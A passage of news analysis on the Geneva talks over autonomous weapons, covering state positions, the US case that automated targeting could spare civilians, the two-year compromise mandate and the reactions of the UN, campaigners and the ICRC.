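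The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency that draws on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

The United States opposes a ban partly because it says these weapons could spare civilians. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, argued that automated identification and engagement can let weapons strike military targets more accurately. That depends on how well the software identifies targets, and the published tests of ship identification are not encouraging. The US government also says that the right level of human judgement varies between weapons and situations, so no single standard would fit all of them. This argument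 has some force under water, where a rule written for aerial drones might forbid a torpedo after its wire breaks.

The compromise gives the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots described the result as weakened, and the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

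The ICRC also pointed to a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, which 163 states had backed in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. That is far more than the hundred or so that wanted binding rules soon, presumably because supporting the resolution committed them to less. The vote still shows that opponents of a treaty are a minority in a forum where they have no veto.

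Supporters of a treaty could take the negotiations elsewhere, as other governments did with anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s. They could then write a clear rule for weapons out of contact without needing agreement from the United States or Russia. But a treaty binds only the countries that join it, and the United States and Russia are both developing armed underwater vehicles.
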